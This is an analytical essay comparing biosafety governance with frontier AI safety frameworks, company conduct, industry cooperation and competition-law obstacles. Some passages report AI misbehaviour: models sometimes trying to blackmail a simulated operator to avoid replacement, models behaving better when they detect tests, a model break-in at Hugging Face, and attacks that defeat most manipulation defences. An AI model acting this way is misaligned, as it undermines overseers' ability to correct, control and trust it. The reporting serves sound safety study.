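Equipment is easier to move between countries than experience. In 2004, a year after the SARS epidemic, France agreed to help China build a laboratory in Wuhan at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. Its design drew on a laboratory in Lyon, where some of the Wuhan staff trained. Builders finished the Wuhan laboratory in early 2015, and researchers began working there with the most dangerous germs about three years later.

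The partners had planned a much longer collaboration. According to French press investigations published in 2020, as many as 50 French scientists were to work in Wuhan, but this never happened, and the joint committee on infectious diseases stopped meeting in 2016. Much of the know-how for high-containment work is hard to write down, so losing those years of shared work probably mattered more than any gaps in the written procedures.

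American diplomats who visited the laboratory reported in January 2018 that it had a serious shortage of trained technicians and investigators. They were arguing for more American help, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But Yuan Zhiming, who directed the laboratory, described similar difficulties across China in a 2019 article. He wrote that several high-level laboratories lacked money for routine maintenance and that part-time researchers often did the work of specialist safety managers. The Wuhan staff had also begun to train others, and that year they published an account of their programme for new users.

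None of this shows how carefully people worked in the building day to day. The French design also didn't determine which experiments took place there. Shi Zhengli, the institute's leading coronavirus researcher, told *Science* in 2020 that her group did its coronavirus work at levels 2 and 3. The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed, but whatever it was, a country can import a level 4 laboratory without adopting its suppliers' judgement about which research belongs in one.

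### The gene-edited babies

By 2018 the norm against creating gene-edited babies was among the best known in biology. In December 2015 an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had declared it irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited the practice in fertility clinics but set no clear criminal penalty.

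In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He knew the ethical debate well. That same week, a journal published ethical principles for embryo editing that he had written with colleagues, an article it later retracted. A Chinese government investigation found that he had used a forged ethical review.

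Several scientists outside China knew of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford gene-editing specialist, said he told He in early 2018 that the idea was reckless and assumed that He would listen. Stephen Quake, He's former adviser at Stanford, urged him to get proper ethical approval. The Associated Press reported that the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy in April, told He that he disapproved, and remained an adviser to one of He's companies until after the news broke. None of them raised the alarm publicly. Stanford later cleared its researchers of any part in the project.

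A private objection stopped Berg in 1971, when he was discussing his plans openly with colleagues whose respect he needed. He Jiankui, by contrast, worked largely in secret and hoped that success would make him famous. The people he told worked in another country, so they had no obvious authority to call, and reporting him might have broken a confidence. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended creating a way to report such research.

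Colleagues had not acted, but a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. A 2021 amendment to China's criminal law made implanting edited human embryos an explicit crime.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Grace identified several conditions that seemed to matter in the recombinant DNA case, including cooperative funders, fear of legal liability and the size of the field. Some of these also exist in AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, their leading researchers often know each other, and lawsuits and new laws are real threats. The Asilomar levels resemble the tiers in frontier safety frameworks. But the biologists shared one scale, so a "moderate" experiment required the same precautions at Stanford as at Harvard, whereas AI companies largely set their own danger thresholds.

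The largest difference between biosafety and AI is public funding. NIH could change a laboratory's behaviour by threatening to withhold its grants, but frontier developers get their money from investors and customers. Grant conditions could still be useful in universities, which the new AI laws mostly don't cover. For example, a funder could require a laboratory to test a specialised biology model for dangerous uses before publishing it.

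Physical containment carries over to AI only in part. Inspectors can visit a data centre as they can a laboratory, and a company can guard a model's weights much as a laboratory guards a virus, but only until the company releases them. The equivalent of Brenner's weakened bacteria would be a model that reliably stops working if stolen, and no such model exists.

AI has even fewer important suppliers than gene synthesis, because a handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips. In 1974 the enzyme seller asked its customers to follow safety practices, and chip companies could, in principle, refuse customers who don't. But screening orders would be harder than it is for DNA, because an order for chips or cloud computing time contains little information about what the customer will build, while a DNA order contains the sequence that a screener needs to see.

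Commercial pressure was weak when the biologists paused. Peterson cites commentators who think the Asilomar approach can work only while a field is new, few scientists are affected and nobody has commercial interests to defend. Frontier AI passed that stage before most of its safety practices existed. In this respect it is more like biotechnology in 1980, when companies were already pressing for looser rules.

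The biologists also had more time. Almost two years passed between their call for a pause and the first Guidelines, and another two before the first major revision. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a rule written at that pace could be out of date before it took effect. Biologists could also test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and relax the rules when the results were reassuring. AI companies have less reliable evidence for such decisions, because a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave better in tests.

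## Whether shared safety documents mean shared conduct

AI companies had no shared scale like the one from Asilomar, so each wrote its own frontier safety framework. Any similarities between the documents therefore come from copying, shared advice or outside demands. Companies publish the frameworks, so researchers can trace a rule from one company to the next and see who later drops it, but it is much harder to find out whether staff follow the rules.

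### How the frameworks spread

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

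Two smaller developers, the South Korean internet company Naver and the American start-up Magic, published frameworks by early July 2024. No other company in Zhu's collection did so for seven months. Then seven published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chip designer NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. The timing, around the Paris deadline, suggests that most of them were keeping a promise to governments rather than responding to a rival. But companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise, and some did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral and Z.ai.

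The first four frameworks shared a general design, and all included a rule for retesting a model as it improved. The rule was usually based on "effective" computing power, which accounts for better training methods.

| Framework | Published | When the company planned to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months |
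| OpenAI | December 2023 | After a twofold increase, among other triggers |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | After a sixfold increase, and every three months of further refinement |
| Naver | June 2024 | After a sixfold increase in performance, and every three months |

Naver's numbers match those Google DeepMind had published a month earlier, which strongly suggests that Naver copied them. The companies at both ends of this chain later dropped the rule. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its fourfold trigger with reports every three to six months, and that July, Naver replaced its performance trigger with criteria based on how people use a system.

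Meta's February 2025 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework share an even more distinctive element, a nearly identical list of tests for deciding which dangers to cover. Both require, for example, that a danger be plausible, "net new" (not something people could already do without the model) and either instantaneous or irremediable. The two companies are unlikely to have written such similar lists independently. But both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the list could have come from shared discussions rather than from one company reading the other's document.

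Companies also copied ways to relax their rules. By September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had clauses that let them take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. Google DeepMind added its clause that month.

### Practices that stay at one company

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, also measured how much the documents leave out. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company's score on each criterion ranged from 0% if it did not mention the practice to 100% if it described the practice fully and firmly. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

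The researchers then calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted its peers' best published practice on each point. An invented example with three companies and three equally important practices shows how this works.

| | Outside audits | Risk officer | Safety drills | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Company B | 10% | 75% | 50% | 45% |
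| Company C | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| **Peer ceiling** | 90% | 75% | 75% | **80%** |

None of these companies scores above 45%, but a company that copied A's audits, B's risk officer and C's drills would score 80% without inventing anything. The gap between that score and the median of 30% therefore measures how far the spread of practices has stalled, since it consists of practices that some companies have written down and others have not adopted.

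For the real companies, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median. The gap between the two varied widely across the four areas that Stelling and colleagues examined.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who can challenge them) | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
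| Analysing risks (setting limits and measuring against them) | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Even the best company scored low in risk analysis, so the others have little to copy. Governance has stronger examples, but most companies scored zero on the same measures. G42 scored 90% for setting up a management committee for AI risk, while nine of the twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for its framework, and eight companies scored zero.

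Tacit knowledge can't explain much of this gap. A company can learn how to set up a risk committee from a document, or from any bank, far more easily than it can learn to search a model for dangerous abilities. A more likely obstacle is that these practices give someone the authority to challenge the chief executive's plans, and rivals and customers can't easily tell whether a company has such a person. Some companies may also follow these practices without describing them in their frameworks.

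Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, so the leaders may have something to learn from them. But a company with less capable models can more easily promise a great deal, because it is less likely to have to act on its promises. G42's third place overall also calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the researchers disclosed. SaferAI's involvement may have made the comparison less fair, but it also suggests that an outside adviser can bring in practices that companies have not picked up by reading each other's documents.

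The scores have other limits:

- They cover promises in one kind of document. Meta narrowly outscored Google DeepMind, although the Future of Life Institute, which also considers tests and published research, ranks them the other way round.
- They reward a company for having a process, even a poor one. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold that it had set far too high.
- They depend on judgement. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50%. Because the ceiling takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, one generous mark is enough to raise it.
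- The standard comes from industries that improved their methods over decades, often after accidents. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what is currently possible.

### Changes that companies did not point out

A company may also drop a practice after adopting it on paper. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, how firmly it bound the company, or what had to happen after a given test result.

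The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's account:

$$\text{Strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad \text{Lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

$M$ is the number of material changes, $S$ is the number the account omits, and $P$ is the number it discloses only partly, for instance by listing a group of rules as changed without describing how.

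Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision made 32 material changes. The company clearly announced eight, partly announced 11 and did not announce 13. Its strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, was therefore 75%, and its lenient rate, which does not, was 41%. One partly announced change concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company had announced that it was sharpening its definitions, but while the old threshold gave a doubling of the pace of progress in 2020–2024 as an example of what would count, the new one referred only to "historical rates".

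Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight made 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. The other four revisions, all xAI's, came with no account.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about 48% of all material changes when 173 new commitments are included, so the frameworks gained commitments while many of the old ones became looser.

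Anthropic's pledge to pause shows why these details matter. The company drew wide attention when it removed the pledge in February 2026, but Zhu found that it had already softened the wording in October 2024. The first framework promised a pause or delay, while the second said the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

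Companies announced some large weakenings plainly. In its change log for April 2026, Meta stated that it had changed the response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, explaining that it was matching the schedule to its legal obligations. The European Code requires a review at least once a year, so the legal minimum apparently gave Microsoft a reason to do less than it had voluntarily promised.

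Several features of the study make the exact percentages uncertain. Language models did the first round of coding and the later consistency checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. These were Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items and produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's final codes. Their codes differed from his mostly on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

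The results also depend on the counting rules. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate from 64% to 49%. With only seven companies, one unusual revision can have a large effect, though the share of weakenings stayed between 67% and 78% when Zhu left out each company in turn. He had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

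### Policies for show and policies that change with knowledge

Like DiMaggio and Powell, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate. In their account, decoupling happens when rules would get in the way of daily work, so managers keep the two separate and avoid looking closely at whether anyone follows the rules. An AI company would be decoupling if it cited its framework to legislators while its executives decided on launches without consulting it.

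Zhu thinks decoupling fits his results because companies were less open about loosening their rules than about tightening them. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to show a real difference. Companies left out both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague when they mentioned a weakening. The people who write these accounts may also spend more time on new safeguards because they are proud of them, without trying to hide anything.

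Weakening a safety framework is poor evidence of decoupling, and in some cases it may show that the document has begun to matter. A company whose framework is purely for show loses nothing by leaving an impressive promise in place, so one that removes a promise probably expects that someone, perhaps its own staff or a regulator, will want it kept. The new state laws strengthen that expectation, since a company can now face a fine for breaking its own framework.

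The weakenings could still be harmful. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific danger thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The draft had never taken effect, and xAI may have decided that the thresholds were poor measures of danger. But it published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed them for that reason or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

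Defenders of revision reply that early policies should change. In 2023 companies were writing rules for abilities that no model yet had, and some of those rules were bound to be wrong. The early gene-splicing rules also became looser as evidence came in. Defenders add that a promise a company can't keep protects nobody. Anthropic defended its 2026 revision partly on these grounds, saying it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable for a company acting alone.

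This is a good argument for changing the rules, but not for making the changes hard to find. A long explanation of why a company changed its rules can still leave unclear which commitments changed. Anthropic's published account of that revision ran to more than 14,000 words, and Stelling and colleagues credited the company with explaining itself at length. Even so, Zhu could not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes from the account.

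Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already does part of this for most of its revisions by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. For one of these revisions, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the company's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. A complete list would let critics know which changes to debate, though it would not prove that a change was wise. Companies could also see which practices a rival had tried and abandoned before copying them.

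### What companies did

Studies of conduct are rarer than studies of documents, and most still depend on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 companies' promises to the White House and gave scores ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Those zeros are weak evidence that the weights were unprotected. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft, and some of the 16 mainly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own. High scores are hard to interpret too, because a company may have been doing the work before it promised anything. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether the commitment had changed anything they did.

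The best evidence that similar safety documents can lead to similar conduct is the extra protection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave new models in 2025, when tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. All three had committed to stronger safeguards if a model became dangerous enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, they reported tighter security, limits on how people could use the models and real-time monitoring. They could have released the models with ordinary protection and argued that the tests were inconclusive, so the rule for uncertain results seems to have influenced their decisions. But the three companies had models of similar ability and faced similar public scrutiny, so they might have acted alike without any such documents.

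xAI behaved differently that summer. It had undertaken in its draft framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. All four companies had published documents of the same general type, so the existence of a framework would have been a poor guide to which of them would report on a new model at launch.

Companies also keep some promises early. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The commitment was demanding and fairly precise, and staff had to do practical work to meet it. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran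 the comparison and judged the result itself.

The largest recent sacrifice for safety did not come from a clear rule in a framework. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and the delay would continue if progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

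Anthropic's framework probably did not require this, since its promises to delay don't apply when less careful rivals are close behind, and Amodei said American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead presented the company's voluntary steps as an early start on complying with legislation he wants governments to pass, and repeated the company's hope for a race to the top.

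Outside pressure may also have played a part. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Investors did not immediately punish Anthropic, whose shares rose 15.9% that day. How much the delay hurts Anthropic will depend on whether rivals use the six weeks to catch up, and nobody will know before January whether the company keeps to it. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause from its framework, so anyone who judged the company only by that document would not have predicted that it would hold back a model nine months later.

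## What lets rival companies share safety methods, and what stops them

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it gave its rivals time to catch up. Companies would lose less to one another if they delayed together, and they would not each have to discover the same flaw if they swapped tests and warnings. Competitors already had a few direct ways to share, and they began to build more in the autumn of 2026. How freely companies can use these channels depends largely on whether they are passing on a general method, describing a particular weakness or agreeing to hold back a product.

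### What members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange

Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists the same six members in 2026 and notes that xAI (now part of SpaceX) and all smaller developers are still not members.

The Forum publishes general guidance that anyone can use, including reports on what a safety framework should contain and how to assess dangerous capabilities. Members share more sensitive material only with each other. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all members had signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into their systems, and new model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that discovers a trick for extracting weapons advice can therefore warn five rivals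 without making the trick public.

Members don't publish what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement or whether a warning has ever led a rival to change its model.

### Testing a rival's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They tested models that were already public, through the public API, and each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published the results in August.

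OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. The Claude models were somewhat easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on most of its tests. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users do things such as make drugs or biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced.

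A company's tests cover only the problems its staff have thought of, so a rival's tests can find problems that more in-house testing would miss. Both companies also let a competitor publish unflattering findings about them. However, the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their launch. Neither company was obliged to repeat the exercise.

A commercial dispute did not end the safety testing arrangement between Anthropic and OpenAI. Shortly before the test results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue. That October, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates tests similar to those it had run on OpenAI's models, so any developer could use the approach without negotiating with Anthropic.

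### Papers with authors from several companies

Staff of rival companies also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, among others. They argued that monitoring models that reason in plain language gives developers a chance to spot harmful intentions, and that changes in training could remove this chance. They urged developers to measure how well the monitoring works. OpenAI published a set of tests for this in December 2025, though it had been working on the problem before the joint paper.

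In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attempts to manipulate a model. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A developer who reads the paper learns not to trust a defence that has been tested only against weak attacks.

Neither project required a company to reveal how an unreleased product works. That probably makes such papers easier to approve, but it also means they convey general lessons better than the details a tester needs.

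### The plans of late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

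The talks concerned a new standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

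According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they went ahead without it after a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

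The comparison with FINRA is misleading in an important respect, because FINRA can enforce its rules. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which is supervised by a government agency and can fine them or expel them from the business. The companies planning the AI body have not said how it would punish anyone, and a developer could apparently ignore it.

The White House arranged a separate agreement at the end of September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, submit to outside assessment, and have a board committee review progress. Microsoft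 and Amazon did not sign.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the Standards Authority | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes |

The Joint Commitment originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force.

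| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

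All of this is voluntary, and the last item is only an aim. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the agreement sets no date for finishing the audit.

Much of the work may also stay private, because the plan for technical controls is the only one of the five items that a company has to announce. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). But other companies can't learn from a report that only the board sees. The Joint Commitment could lead more companies to hire auditors while each company's methods and mistakes stay secret.

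The government may yet add some force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the agreement binding.

### How far competition law stands in the way

American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint decision by AI companies to hold back their models could look like an agreement to limit supply, which courts often treat the same way as price-fixing. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

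Exchanging information about a dangerous flaw is much safer legally, and *Just Security* presumes that current law allows some of it. The obstacle is uncertainty about what is allowed. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion, but the answer often takes months. A researcher who wants to phone a counterpart about a new attack may give up if lawyers have to review the call first.

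Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a useful test of whether competition law holds companies back. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). American developers would all benefit commercially from stopping this, so lack of motive can hardly explain their reluctance to discuss it. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that competition law had made its members cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not talked at all about ways to stop it.

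But the people who describe the law as an obstacle often want to change it. The *Just Security* article's authors had drafted a proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of a bill that would create one. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. Both sides could be right, since writing testing standards carries less legal risk than agreeing to delay a model. Other companies' lawyers may also be more cautious than OpenAI's.

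In July 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, weapons of mass destruction, and models that humans can no longer control.

| What companies might do | Under current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety test for anyone to use | Little risk | Little change |
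| Privately share details of a covered risk | Probably legal in many cases, but uncertain | Protected if they act in good faith and only for security |
| Agree to delay a model because of a covered risk | Serious risk of breaking the law | Protected if they notify the Justice Department first and act only to reduce the risk |
| Fix prices or divide up customers | Illegal | Still illegal |

Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove they qualified for it. Even then, the government could ask a court to stop them if their cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Any company that received information would need internal controls to limit using it for other purposes. Those limits could cause problems for a safety team whose new filter would also improve a product.

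The exemption would cover only the six risks, which leaves out many safety practices, such as methods for handling conversations with suicidal users. The Justice Department would also have to withhold companies' notices of a joint delay from the public, so smaller developers might not learn that their largest rivals had agreed to one.

The bill's progress is unclear. Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 15 September, Bloomberg cited an unnamed person as saying that the Banks–Schiff bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations, so it may since have been dropped. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and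 Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the defence bill had passed the House and a Senate committee by mid-October. Neither version of the exemption was known to have become law by early December.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that some AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their position from competitors.

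Officials seem unlikely to prosecute companies for keeping the promises in the Joint Commitment. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the FTC in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the dates. But private companies and state governments can also bring competition cases, and informal approval from Washington would not stop them.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A company that has spent months learning how to bring out everything a model can do may not want to teach its rivals, because the same techniques can help them build better products. Trade secrecy therefore stops companies from sharing details of training, the design of safety filters and the more advanced testing methods. It is less of an obstacle to sharing findings about whether a general approach works.

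A company can share trade secrets with a rival and keep its legal protection if the rival promises to keep them confidential, so trade secrecy limits sharing only as much as the company wants. Letting a rival test its public models reveals little, but giving a rival access to an unreleased model could reveal the company's plans.

Security concerns are harder to overcome. A list of prompts that extract instructions for making a virus is dangerous no matter which company holds it, and a description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Each additional recipient could leak this information.

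Companies can still share a warning without the most dangerous details. Cybersecurity specialists often publish general advice and share the technical details only within smaller, trusted groups. The team that found a gap in DNA screening likewise told the software's developers before telling the public. The Forum's agreement suits this approach but leaves out smaller developers, which may have the same flaw and fewer staff to find it.

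### Fear of lawsuits

If a company tells its rivals that its model once escaped a test environment, someone the model later harms could use that message in court as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Liability therefore discourages companies from sharing incidents and near misses more than from sharing tests.

According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A company that follows this advice may promise less or word its commitments more vaguely.

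No general rule prevents companies from discussing their failures, so lawyers can manage this risk but not remove it. The Banks–Schiff bill would not help much, because it protects companies only from competition law. Its sponsors modelled the bill on the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which also protected companies from some other lawsuits.

Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation on safety, and aviation has a partial answer to this problem. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, though not for accidents or crimes. An AI equivalent would need similar limits, or companies could use it to escape responsibility for serious harm.

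Liability can also encourage companies to adopt a practice. As with the gene-splicing guidelines, a court could treat a common test as the standard of reasonable care, which gives companies a reason to follow a published standard. But liability also makes them reluctant to describe their failures, even though those descriptions would help improve the standard.

### Methods that do not fit another company's models

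Some safety methods are hard to transfer between companies even when everyone is willing to share. A tool for interpreting one model's internal workings usually must be retrained to work on another. A monitor that checks a model's written reasoning is little use to outsiders who cannot see that reasoning. Filters that a company runs on its own servers do not protect copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

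OpenAI and Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in 2025. Both warned against treating their results as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models better and had less access to the other's.

Legal permission to share a safety tool doesn't make it work on another company's model. When companies can't share a finished tool, they can often share the method for building it, though the recipient still has to adapt that method to its own models. Developers have to do some of this work anyway whenever they replace one of their own models, so they have reason to prefer methods that are easy to adapt.

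### Fast rules or easy rules

Supporters of self-regulation argue that it would spread practices faster than anything else, because the people who know the most about testing work at these companies and could update a standard in weeks. Congress is slower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in the strictest proposal would take effect only after 18 months. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the voluntary agreement a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions open.

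After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies quickly set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and pass on good practices. The companies cooperated because another accident at any of their plants could have turned the public against them all. But the institute also had the backing of a government regulator. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success before the regulator closed the plant in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty.

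Chemical companies had less success without such a threat. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical makers adopted after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India. They found no evidence that members improved their environmental performance faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no effective way to punish members who did little. So far, the AI companies' plans look more like Responsible Care.

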